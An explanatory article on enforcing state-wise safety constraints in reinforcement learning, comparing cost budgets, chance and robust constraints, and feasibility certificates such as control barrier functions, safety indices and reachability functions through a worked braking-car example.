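# Enforcing state constraints at every step in learned policies: feasibility certificates, shields and safety filters

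## What does it mean for a learned policy to satisfy a constraint at every step?

Reinforcement learning trains software to control something, such as a drone or a car, by trial and error. The software takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The training produces a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Nothing in this procedure prevents the policy from causing harm. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which also raises its risk of collision. A designer can subtract a penalty for each collision, but a fast policy that occasionally crashes may still earn more total reward than a slower, safer one.

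Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints alongside the reward. The strictest constraints forbid certain states at every step. For example, a car must never hit an obstacle. Researchers enforce such constraints in two main ways. Some look for a *feasibility certificate*, a function of the state that is zero or negative only where the constraint can be satisfied forever. Others put a *safety filter* between the policy and the machine, which checks each proposed action at runtime and replaces it if it would lead to an unsafe state. Both approaches need a precise definition of the constraint, and published work uses several definitions that are far from equivalent.

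### The braking car

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an emergency braking task that is small enough to work out by hand. A car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its *state*, written x, is everything one needs to predict what comes next: here the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The *action* is the acceleration a, which the controller can set anywhere between −10 m/s² (full braking) and 0 (coasting). Time advances in steps of 0.1 s. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state:

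dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 0.1 vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.1 aₜ

The car can stop but cannot reverse, so v never falls below zero. The distance it covers in a step depends on its speed at the start of that step, so braking now reduces only the distance covered in later steps.

The reward in this task is −a², which is highest when the car doesn't brake and falls as it brakes harder. A policy that maximized only this reward would coast into the obstacle. The *constraint function* h rules this out. It is a function of the state that is zero or negative exactly when the constraint holds. For the car, h(x) = −d, where d is the distance to the obstacle, so h is negative before contact, zero at contact, and positive if the car is "past" the face of the obstacle. A *state-wise constraint* requires h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every time step t, and the learning problem is to find the policy that collects the most reward among those that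 satisfy it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the problem in the same form.

If a car has fixed dynamics and a fixed starting point, a deterministic policy produces one trajectory, which either satisfies the constraint at every step or does not. Real systems start in different places and encounter wind and wet roads, so the same policy produces a different trajectory on each run. A claim that the policy satisfies the constraint must therefore specify which runs it covers.

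### Four requirements

The most popular answer is a budget on the average. A *Markov decision process*, the standard formal model behind reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a reward, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost cₜ ≥ 0 at each step, often 1 on a step that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and a budget b. An acceptable policy satisfies

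E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ b,

where E stands for the average over episodes and an episode is one run from start to finish. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for research on safe exploration and presented Safety Gym, a suite of simulated control tasks, alongside it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven ways of writing a safety constraint and explain the appeal of this one: the total cost has the same structure as the total reward, so an algorithm can treat the two alike.

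The usual budget on Safety Gymnasium, a later suite of the same kind, is 25. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026), for example, uses it on ten tasks. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, and a policy never breaks the rule in 95% of them but breaks it on 400 steps in each of the other 5%. Its average cost is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so it passes. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "expectation myopia", because a policy can offset rare catastrophic episodes with a large number of safe ones.

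The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports 40 test episodes for one trained policy per task. Costs stayed near zero on the locomotion tasks, but in the worst navigation episodes violations accumulated over substantial parts of the run. One policy per task is weak evidence of how common such bursts are. Even without bursts, the budget allows substantial cost. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent on a navigation task stays within the limit with a mean cost of 23.3 per episode and a confidence interval that extends as much as 11.4 to one side of the mean.

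A constraint can instead limit the worst step of each episode. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bounds the expected value of the largest cost along a trajectory. They argue that a separate constraint on every transition would be intractable, because the work grows almost with the cube of the episode length. Their method keeps a running record M of the highest cost so far. When a step's cost c exceeds M, the record rises by c − M; otherwise it stays the same. These increments add up to the maximum, so methods built for sums can be applied. How long a violation lasts no longer matters, but the constraint still averages over episodes. If the car ends half a metre past the face of the obstacle in 5% of trips and stays clear in all the others, its expected worst violation is 2.5 cm. The survey by Zhao and colleagues uses "state-wise" for a hard limit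 on every transition, whereas the guarantee in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, from the same group, holds in expectation.

A *chance constraint* limits how often things may go wrong at all:

P(h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t in the episode) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ a small number such as 0.05. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the natural form for many robotic requirements such as collision avoidance, and they point out that it is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost. It matters that "for every t" stands inside the probability. Some authors bound the risk of each step separately, which is weaker. If the bad steps of the bursting policy fall evenly across the episode, any given step is bad with probability 2%, although 5% of episodes are bad, and over long runs small risks of this sort compound. *Learning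 Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses yet another variant, a bound on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, so that an episode with a few violations can still count as a success. The paper also explains why chance constraints are harder to work with than averages. Whether a policy qualifies depends on the distribution of costs around the threshold, and a small error in the model can push probability from one side of it to the other.

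The strictest requirement does not use probability. A *disturbance* is anything that affects the next state and that the controller does not choose, such as a gust or a patch of ice. Suppose we can state bounds on the disturbances. A policy is *robustly* safe if h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step under every sequence of disturbances within those bounds. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that this is equivalent to the chance constraint with δ = 0, provided the probability distribution covers the whole range of allowed disturbances. For any δ above zero, failures remain possible even when all the modelling assumptions are true. They consider that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troubling for a car, because many dangerous events on the road are extreme and therefore rare, so a statistical assessment can miss them.

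The table applies the four requirements to the bursting policy and to two others, with a cost of 1 for each violating step.

| Requirement | 400 violations in 5% of episodes | 20 violations in every episode | 1,000 violations in 3% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes | 30, fails |
| Average worst-step cost at most 0.05 | 0.05, passes | 1, fails | 0.03, passes |
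| Clean episode with probability at least 0.95 | 0.95, passes | 0, fails | 0.97, passes |
| Clean under every allowed disturbance | fails | fails | fails |

The policy with the fewest bad episodes exceeds the budget, while a policy that violates the constraint in every episode stays within it. The second and third rows agree only because each cost is 0 or 1, so the average worst-step cost equals the share of bad episodes. The two rows differ when costs are graded, for example by the depth of a violation.

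Wachi and colleagues link the budget to the chance constraint using the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 violations per episode would therefore guarantee that at least 95% of episodes have no violations. A budget of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. Yang and colleagues note that when the budget is zero, the cumulative constraint amounts to the state-wise one.

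One problem with setting the cost budget to zero is that expected cost can't be measured exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that this would take infinitely many trajectories, and in practice one averages over a few. A policy that fails in one episode out of a thousand will show no failures in a test of 100 episodes about 90% of the time. The same paper's safety theorem bounds average cost "with probability at least 1 − 2δ". This can be misread as a chance constraint on what the robot does, because the theorem states a probability, but that probability covers the randomness of the learning process.

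### When the constraint holds and the car is already lost

A controller cannot meet a state-wise constraint, including the robust requirement, by checking it only at the current step or even a few steps ahead. Budgets tend to obscure this difficulty.

Under full braking from 10 m/s, the car loses 1 m/s per step. It covers 1.0 m in the first step, 0.9 m in the second, down to 0.1 m in the tenth, and then stops, having travelled 5.5 m in total. The formula v²/(2 × 10) gives 5 m for continuous braking. The extra half metre comes from the delay noted above, since each step uses the speed from before the braking takes effect. If the car starts braking 5.5 m from the obstacle, it just touches it as it stops, but if it starts at 5 m, it does not stop in time.

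| Step | Speed (m/s) | Distance, starting at 5.5 m | Distance, starting at 5.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

At d = 5 m and v = 10 m/s, the constraint function is −5, so the constraint is satisfied. It remains satisfied for seven more steps, but the car collides on the eighth even under full braking, which is the best it can do. The collision was therefore already unavoidable at step 0. Yang and colleagues show this happening to a controller that plans five steps ahead and has no constraint on the final state of its plan. The controller keeps driving because it predicts no violation within its planning horizon, and when the obstacle comes within that horizon,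 it brakes as hard as it can but too late to avoid the collision.

We therefore need to distinguish two sets of states. The *constrained set* contains all states that do not violate the constraint now, which for the car means d ≥ 0 at any speed. A *safe set* contains only states from which the controller can satisfy the constraint at all future times. Hsu and colleagues warn that the two are easy to confuse, and give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

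### Control invariance

Verifying a constraint at all future times would take infinitely many checks, but a property of a single step can replace them. A set of states is *control-invariant* if, from each state in it, some action keeps the next state in the set. If a control-invariant set also lies entirely within the constrained set, a controller that starts in the control-invariant set can take such an action at every step and never violate the constraint.

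For example, the car at d = 6 m and v = 10 m/s is safe because it needs 5.5 m to stop. Its next distance is 5 m whatever it does, so its action changes only its next speed. If it coasts, it arrives at 5 m with 10 m/s, the lost state from the table. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it arrives with 9.5 m/s and needs exactly 5 m to stop. Braking of at least 5 m/s² keeps it in the set of states from which it can still stop. Any gentler braking takes it out of that set permanently, even though contact is still most of a second away.

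The *maximal safe set* is the largest control-invariant set within the constrained set. It exists because the union of any number of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, since every state in the union has an action that keeps it in whichever set it came from. The maximal safe set contains every state from which some policy can keep the constraint forever. After one step of such a policy, the rest of the trajectory still satisfies the constraint, so the next state has the same property and these states form a control-invariant set. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding equivalence for what they call the maximum endlessly feasible region. For the car, the maximal safe set consists of all states whose distance is at least the stopping distance, which is 0.05 × v × (v + 1) metres at whole-number speeds.

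Smaller safe sets are often easy to find. The states in which the car is parked form one, because a parked car can stay parked. Hsu and colleagues similarly note that a robot can stay safe by never moving, but that customers may return it. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderate traffic. A useful safe set must therefore be large enough for the system to do its task. Yang and colleagues think the set's size also affects performance, since the best trajectories may pass through states that a small set excludes.

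### Conditions that no method can do without

A policy can guarantee that it satisfies the constraints at every step only if it starts inside the maximal safe set. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states this as an equivalence: a controller can guarantee the constraints for all time, under bounded disturbances, if and only if the state lies in a robust control-invariant set. No controller can guarantee this from 5 m at 10 m/s, so a better policy or more training would not help.

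The system also needs enough *control authority*, meaning that its actions must be strong enough to keep it within the constraint. If the road is slick and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 5.5 m to 10.5 m. States at that speed with between 5.5 m and 10.5 m of room to stop are then no longer in the maximal safe set. With no brakes, only a stationary car is safe.

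Finally, the controller must be able to withstand the disturbances. If wear can weaken the brakes by up to 2 m/s², the car must plan for 8 m/s² and needs more room, 6.76 m, but the problem remains solvable. If the obstacle can move 1 cm closer at every step, however, the robust safe set is empty, even though the disturbance is small and bounded. The car cannot reverse, so the obstacle will eventually hit it from any starting distance, even if it is parked.

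A robust guarantee is therefore a claim about a system and its assumed bounds. Hsu and colleagues compare these assumptions to the *operational design domain* of an autonomous vehicle, the list of conditions (weather, road type, time of day) in which its makers expect it to work, and they reject the complaint that safety guarantees aim at "absolute safety". They also caution that a guarantee at discrete steps does not by itself cover the moments in between. This is harmless for the braking car because its distance only shrinks, so if it is clear at the end of a step, it was clear throughout.

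The survey by Zhao and colleagues separates methods whose final policy is safe from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe during training. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* states that no method can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. For example, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s, 8 m from an obstacle, might stop with 2.5 m to spare or need 2.5 m more than it has, depending on its brakes, and a learner with no information about the brakes cannot determine which.

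## How can the zero-sublevel set of a function certify permanent safety?

A controller that starts in a control-invariant set inside the constrained set can stay safe forever, but only if it can tell which states belong to the control-invariant set. That set usually contains infinitely many states, so the controller can't store it as a list, but a function can describe it. If F assigns a number to every state, its *zero-sublevel set* consists of the states where F(x) ≤ 0, so the controller can check whether a state belongs by evaluating F once. For the braking car, F(x) = max(v, −d) ≤ 0 exactly when the car is parked and has not passed the face of the obstacle.

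Yang and colleagues call feasibility certificates *feasibility functions*. Some come from control theory and others from reinforcement learning, and their formulas look quite different. The theory that connects them starts from the difference between the constraint a task imposes and the constraint an algorithm checks.

### The task's constraint and the algorithm's constraint

No algorithm can check h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at infinitely many steps, so its designer substitutes a finite list of constraints, g(x₀) ≤ 0 through g(xₙ) ≤ 0, on the current state and n predicted ones. Yang and colleagues call the original requirement the *real-time constraint* and the substitute the *virtual-time constraint*. The real-time constraint is fixed, but the designer may choose any g and n as long as g(x₀) ≤ 0 implies h(x₀) ≤ 0.

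The simplest choice is g = h for the next n steps. With n = 1, the car must be clear of the obstacle now and one step from now. Its next distance is d − 0.1v however hard it brakes, so this constraint never restricts the controller. The car can coast until the obstacle is less than one step away, and then no action satisfies the constraint.

A state is *initially feasible* if at least one policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint from there. It is *endlessly feasible* if, in addition, every later state is initially feasible whichever permitted policy the controller follows. The definition covers every permitted policy because the constraint only determines which policies are permitted, and the controller then chooses among them by reward. In the braking car's case, the reward favours coasting. The older theory of *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead,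 carries out the first action and plans again, typically requires only that some permitted action keep the next planning problem solvable.

The state at 6 m and 10 m/s is in the maximal safe set. With n = 1, it is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible, because the constraint also permits coasting to the lost state at 5 m. Under this constraint, only the states of a parked car are endlessly feasible.

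Yang and colleagues measured the initially feasible and endlessly feasible regions by running a planner on the braking task from every state of a grid. With short horizons, some cars that started inside the maximal safe set crashed, and the planner still found solutions in states where a crash was already unavoidable. As the horizon n increased, the endlessly feasible region grew and the initially feasible region shrank. At n = 10, both were almost the same as the maximal safe set.

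That ten-step horizon is slightly too short, even though a car braking fully from 10 m/s stops in ten steps. If the car is 6.4 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, a ten-step plan can coast for one step, brake for the other nine and end exactly at the obstacle, still moving at 1 m/s. The plan satisfies the constraint, but after the first step the car has 5.4 m left and needs 5.5 m to stop.

The theory proves that, in general, if a constraint is already weaker than the task's own, weakening it further can only enlarge the initially feasible region and shrink the endlessly feasible one. Constraints stricter than the task's own don't follow this rule, but they can exclude states from which the car could have stopped.

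A good constraint makes the initially feasible region equal to the endlessly feasible region. Showing that a state is initially feasible takes a single policy that satisfies a finite list of inequalities, whereas endless feasibility involves every permitted policy at every future step. When the regions are equal, checking initial feasibility also establishes endless feasibility. Equality requires the initially feasible region to lie inside the maximal safe set, and every state in the region to have an action that leads back into it. Yang and colleagues give two constraints that make the regions equal. One imposes h on infinitely many predicted steps, which is the original problem again. The other imposes h now and requires the next state to be in the maximal safe set, which presupposes that we know the set. A feasibility certificate avoids both problems because it needs neither an infinite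 list of inequalities nor the maximal safe set.

### Why one step is enough

Write f(x, u) for the state that follows x when the controller takes action u. Suppose that a function F has two properties:

1. If F(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
2. If F(x) ≤ 0, then some action u gives F(f(x, u)) ≤ 0.

If the controller starts at a state x₀ with F(x₀) ≤ 0 and always takes an action that property 2 provides, then F(x₁) ≤ 0. Property 2 therefore applies again at x₁ and gives F(x₂) ≤ 0. The argument repeats at every step, so F(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t. By property 1, h(xₜ) ≤ 0 as well, so the constraint holds at every step.

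The proof also covers bounded disturbances if we strengthen property 2 to require that the same action work for every allowed disturbance. The rest of the proof doesn't change.

The constraint function h always has property 1, but for the car it lacks property 2. At 0.5 m and 10 m/s, h is negative, but every action leads to a collision on the next step. The function max(v, −d) has both properties, although its zero-sublevel set is useless for driving. Proving a small set safe implies nothing about the states outside it. In a second experiment by Yang and colleagues, where a simulated unicycle steered around a circular obstacle, some runs that began outside the certified set still avoided the obstacle.

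Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the continuous-time version of this argument to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a smooth function F whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary F = 0, a system without control inputs stays in the zero-sublevel set exactly when F is not increasing along the system's motion at any boundary point. For a system with inputs, at least one action must satisfy this condition at each boundary point.

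*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes *controlled invariance*, which means that some controller can keep the state in the set, from *forward invariance*, which means that a particular controller does keep it there. It also calls a barrier function a *candidate* until someone has verified the required inequality at every relevant state.

### Barrier functions and safety indices

One family of certificates describes a control-invariant set directly. Its best-known member is the *control barrier function*. In discrete time, Yang and colleagues require that B(x) > 0 wherever h(x) > 0, and that at every state some action leads to a next state x′ with

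B(x′) − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x)).

Here α is a strictly increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. Inside the set, B(x) ≤ 0, so the inequality limits any increase in B to |α(B(x))|. This is at most the distance from B(x) to zero, so B(x′) ≤ 0 and property 2 holds. For example, if α(z) = 0.1z and B(x) = −10, then B(x′) can be at most −9.

Earlier barrier conditions did not allow B to rise at all. Ames and colleagues explain that this makes every smaller sublevel set invariant too, which restricts the system far more than safety requires. A car under such a rule could never reduce its safety margin. The term α(B) lets the system move towards the boundary but slows it as it gets closer. Ames and colleagues also show that, in continuous time, if some controller keeps the system in a compact set of this form, and the slope of the defining function does not vanish on the boundary, then that function is a control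 barrier function on the set. The condition therefore excludes no safe set of this kind, but it doesn't determine which set the designer should choose.

For the braking car, Yang and colleagues wrote the barrier by hand as

B(x) = −d + kv².

The speed term is quadratic because braking at a constant rate takes a distance proportional to the square of the speed. The term also lets the brakes affect B on the next step, which they could not do if B were −d. The parameter k sets the distance the barrier requires, which at 10 m/s is 50 m for k = 0.5 and 5 m for k = 0.05.

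In the experiments, the region certified with k = 0.05 was much larger than the one certified with k = 0.5. Cars inside it kept their speed for a while before slowing down, while cars with k = 0.5 braked at once. For each value of k, the initially and endlessly feasible regions matched, as the theory predicts for a valid barrier, so the stricter barrier (k = 0.5) excluded usable states without making the remaining ones safer.

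The experiments used α(z) = 0.1z. Coasting at 10 m/s brings the car 1 m closer per step and raises B by 1. With this α, the barrier permits that increase only while B is −10 or lower, so the car must begin to brake at 60 m with k = 0.5 and at 15 m with k = 0.05. A constraint that only required B(x′) ≤ 0 would let the car with k = 0.05 coast until 6 m. Yang and colleagues observed the same effect when they compared two constraints with identical certified sets. The planner with the barrier constraint drove more cautiously, because that constraint forbids crossing the boundary and also limits how fast the car may approach it.

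A *safety index* is built from the constraint function and its rates of change:

φ = h + k₁ḣ + k₂ḧ + … ,

where each dot denotes one derivative with respect to time. The sum continues until the next derivative depends directly on the action. The coefficients must make all roots of the polynomial 1 + k₁s + k₂s² + … negative real numbers. For the car, h = −d and ḣ = v, so the simplest index is φ = −d + kv. Its certificate is max{φ, h}, which keeps the certified states inside the constrained set. In discrete time, the controller must choose an action with

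φ(x′) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0},

where η ≥ 0 sets how fast the index must fall when it is positive. Inside the set, the index may rise freely up to zero, so a car under this constraint brakes later than under a barrier.

The linear index demands a distance proportional to speed, whereas the true stopping distance grows roughly with its square. The designer may therefore replace h in the sum with another function that describes the same constrained set. Yang and colleagues used

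φ = 0.12 − dᵖ + kv

and varied p and k. Limited brakes impose a further condition, since some available action must be able to stop φ from rising when φ = 0. For this index, a design rule from earlier work reduces the condition to

p(0.12 + k·v_max)^((p−1)/p) / k ≤ 10 / v_max,

where v_max is the top speed and 10 is the maximum braking in m/s².

The choice p = 2, k = 5 breaks the rule because, for a top speed of 10 m/s, the left side is about 2.8 and the right side is 1. In the experiment, the endlessly feasible region was smaller than the initially feasible one, so some states that passed the check at first failed it later.

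For example, at 7.1 m and 10 m/s, φ is −0.29, so the state is in the certified set. After one step of full braking, the car is at 6.1 m and 9 m/s, and φ is 7.91. The car can still avoid a collision, because it needs only 4.5 m to stop from 9 m/s. Every state in the certified set is physically safe, but no action from this one keeps φ at or below zero. A controller that relies on the index would therefore have no permitted action, even though ordinary braking would prevent a collision.

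With p = 0.5 and k = 0.23, the left side falls to about 0.9, which satisfies the rule. Yang and colleagues report that the resulting set matches the maximal safe set.

### Compressing the future into one number

The other family starts from a policy and combines all future values of the constraint under that policy into one number, which is zero or negative exactly when no violation ever occurs. Yang and colleagues call this *constraint aggregation* and describe three common versions. Let c(x) be 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise, and let γ be a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which gives later events less weight.

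The *cost value function* adds up the discounted future violations:

F(x₀) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A constrained Markov decision process limits this sum on average, but here the threshold is zero and applies to each state separately.

The *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function* records the worst value of the constraint function along the whole trajectory:

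F(x₀) = max over t of h(xₜ).

If the worst value is at most zero, all the others are too. The name comes from a branch of control theory that computes which states can reach a given target. Here the target is the set of states that violate the constraint.

The *constraint decay function* uses the number of steps N before the first violation:

F(x₀) = γᴺ.

F equals 1 if the constraint is already violated and is smaller the later the violation occurs. If the constraint is never violated, the time to violation N is infinite and F is zero.

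The table gives all three for a car at 10 m/s that brakes fully, with γ = 0.9.

| Starting distance | Steps to first violation | Cost value | Reachability | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 4 | 6.56 | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| 5.0 m | 8 | 4.30 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 5.5 m | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.0 m | never | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

All three functions give the same zero-sublevel set, but the reachability function also gives the margin in metres. From 8 m the car stops 2.5 m short, and from 5 m it goes half a metre too far. The other two functions are zero across the whole safe region because they count violations and don't measure how close the car came to one. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer the reachability function when the constraint is a continuous quantity such as distance.

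None of these functions requires a simulation of the entire future from each state. Each value follows from the value at the next state x′ under the policy:

| Function | Recursive equation |
|---|---|
| Cost value | F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′) |
| Reachability | F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)} |
| Constraint decay | F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF(x′) |

A car that starts 5 m from the obstacle ends up parked half a metre past its face, so the reachability function F is 0.5 there. One step earlier, h is lower, but F is still 0.5 because it is the maximum of h over the current and future states. F is therefore also 0.5 at the start, where h is −5, and this positive value already indicates a collision.

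The equations for cost value and constraint decay can be solved by iteration from any initial guess for F. Each step inserts the current guess on the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. This shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to the true function. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) includes this error reduction in its definition of a feasibility function and shows that all functions meeting the definition identify the same safe region.

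The reachability equation as written lacks this property. For instance, if h never exceeds 100, the constant function F = 100 also solves the equation, so repeated updates starting from that guess would never change it. In practice, researchers fix this by adding a discount to the equation, which slightly changes the function.

### From one policy to the maximal safe set

A function computed for one policy certifies only the states from which that policy stays safe. A car that always brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so its reachability function is positive 8 m from an obstacle, although harder braking would avoid the collision. An undertrained policy may have a very small certified region. In Yang and colleagues' braking experiments, the endlessly feasible region of a learned policy was small after 10 training iterations and close to the maximal safe set after 10,000.

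The terminology can be misleading. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), for example, calls the constrained set the "safe set" and uses "feasible set" for the states that a given policy keeps safe.

To certify every state that any policy could keep safe, one replaces F(x′) in the recursive equation with minᵤ F(x′), its lowest value over all available actions. For the reachability function this gives

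F(x) = max{h(x), minᵤ F(x′)}.

The function's value at a state is the worst future violation under the policy that best avoids it. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) shows that the function's zero-sublevel set is the largest feasible set, or maximal safe set. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same characterization for policies trained on recorded data.

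Yu and colleagues also note that a policy that always takes the minimizing action pursues only safety. The braking car, for example, would brake fully at 100 m, before it needs to. They therefore use the recursive equation for an arbitrary policy, which lets them certify one that also pursues reward.

The two families overlap. If a policy never violates the constraint starting from x, it never violates it starting from the next state either. The zero-sublevel set of an exact aggregation function is therefore control-invariant, and the proof by induction applies to it.

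Ames and colleagues build a barrier function this way. They choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving or hard braking, and record the worst constraint value along it. Apart from its sign, this is the manoeuvre's reachability function, and under mild smoothness conditions it is also a valid control barrier function. They don't need to prove in advance that the manoeuvre works everywhere, because the function is positive wherever the manoeuvre fails.

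### What each method needs

The choice between the families depends largely on what the designer knows about the system. Verifying a barrier function or a safety index means showing that some action keeps the next state in the set, which requires a model of the dynamics. Yang and colleagues recommend this approach for systems with few state variables and known dynamics.

Even with a model, the method is not guaranteed to produce the maximal safe set, because the designer chooses a formula that determines the set's shape before knowing what the right shape is. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) lists the same two limitations. For the braking car, one parameter happened to give approximately the right shape. For more complicated systems, Yang and colleagues note that designers typically need another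 tool, such as reachability analysis, to tune a barrier towards the maximal set.

Aggregation functions do not require a guess about shape, and in principle all three can recover the maximal safe set in any system. They can also be learned without a model, because the recursive equation for a given policy involves only the current state and the next one, which an agent can observe by running the policy.

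| Certificate | Needs a model? | Can recover the maximal safe set? |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Yes, to verify it | Only if the designer finds the right function |
| Safety index | Yes, to verify it | Only if the chosen form fits |
| Cost value, reachability and constraint decay functions | No, if observed transitions suffice | Yes, if computed exactly for the safest actions |

In many practical cases, the reachability function can't be computed exactly. The classical method divides the state space into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This method is easy to use for a car with two variables but infeasible for a robot arm with fourteen. Neural networks can approximate the function in larger systems, but Yang and colleagues caution that the zero-sublevel set of such an approximation may not be invariant.

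Reachability analysis is still a useful benchmark on small problems. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a certified set from a learned backup policy, which must bring the system to a known safe region within a fixed time. For a unicycle-type vehicle with a three-second limit, the set covered 98.18% of the grid points that reachability analysis marked as safe. This shows that a learned set can come close to the maximal one on a small problem. The comparison used a single speed of 5 m/s and two other state variables, so it does not show how coverage changes with dimension.

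The constraint decay function can account for uncertainty in the designer's model. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), N is the smallest number of steps to a violation under any transition the uncertain model allows. The function takes a state and an action as input, so its sign also shows whether an action is acceptable in that state. As the model becomes more precise, it excludes some of the transitions that lead to violations, and the certified set can grow.

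Whichever function is chosen, the certificate replaces constraints on every future step with one inequality, but that inequality must still hold at every state where the policy will operate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a continuous state space therefore imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each state, whereas a limit on average cost imposes only one.

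### How a time step can invalidate a certificate

The barrier with k = 0.05 illustrates how easily a plausible certificate can fail. It is the function

F(x) = −d + v²/20,

and v²/20 is the textbook stopping distance for continuous braking. Yang and colleagues also use this formula as the reachability function of full braking, and they describe its zero-sublevel set as equal to the maximal safe set. That is true in continuous time, but the car in their experiments moves in steps of 0.1 s and needs more room.

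At 5 m and 10 m/s, F is zero, so the state counts as safe. After one step of full braking, the car is at 4 m and 9 m/s, and F = −4 + 4.05 = 0.05. No action gives a lower F, because the next distance is the same for every action and full braking gives the lowest speed. Property 2 therefore fails. F rises by another 0.05 at each step and ends at 0.5, the half metre by which the car overshoots.

A different α in the barrier condition would not help, because at B = 0 every choice of α requires B(x′) ≤ 0, which no action achieves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose α empirically and did not verify the condition. Even the very cautious barrier with k = 0.5 has a tiny flaw of this kind below 0.2 m/s, where it requires up to 5 mm less room than the car covers in a single step.

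The correct function follows from adding up the steps. Let n be the whole part of v, so that n = 9 for a speed of 9.5 m/s. Under full braking, the car travels for one step at each of the speeds v, v − 1, …, v − n and then stops. The distance it covers is

S(v) = 0.1[(n + 1)v − n(n + 1)/2],

and the certificate is F(x) = −d + S(v). At 10 m/s, S is 0.1 × (110 − 55) = 5.5 m, as the step-by-step calculation in the braking table gave.

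This certificate is valid because full braking keeps the car in the set. At speeds of at least 1 m/s, the stopping distance is the distance travelled in the first step plus the stopping distance from the next speed: S(v) = 0.1v + S(v − 1). If d ≥ S(v), then after one step of full braking the remaining distance d − 0.1v is at least S(v − 1), so the car is still in the set. Below 1 m/s, the car stops after one more step, in which it travels exactly S(v) = 0.1v, so it has enough room.

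The set is also maximal. Each action can reduce the car's speed by at most 1, and S increases with speed. If d < S(v), the remaining distance is therefore still too short after any action, and it stays too short until the car hits the obstacle.

| Speed | Room required by v²/20 | Room actually needed, S(v) | Room required by the safety index with p = 0.5, k = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.12 m |
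| 5 m/s | 1.25 m | 1.50 m | 1.61 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.00 m | 5.50 m | 5.86 m |

The safety index leaves the car enough room to stop at every speed because it includes the constant 0.12, which Yang and colleagues added to absorb small numerical errors. Below about 0.85 m/s, the index can still become slightly positive during full braking, so strictly speaking its zero-sublevel set is not invariant either, although the car stops in time.

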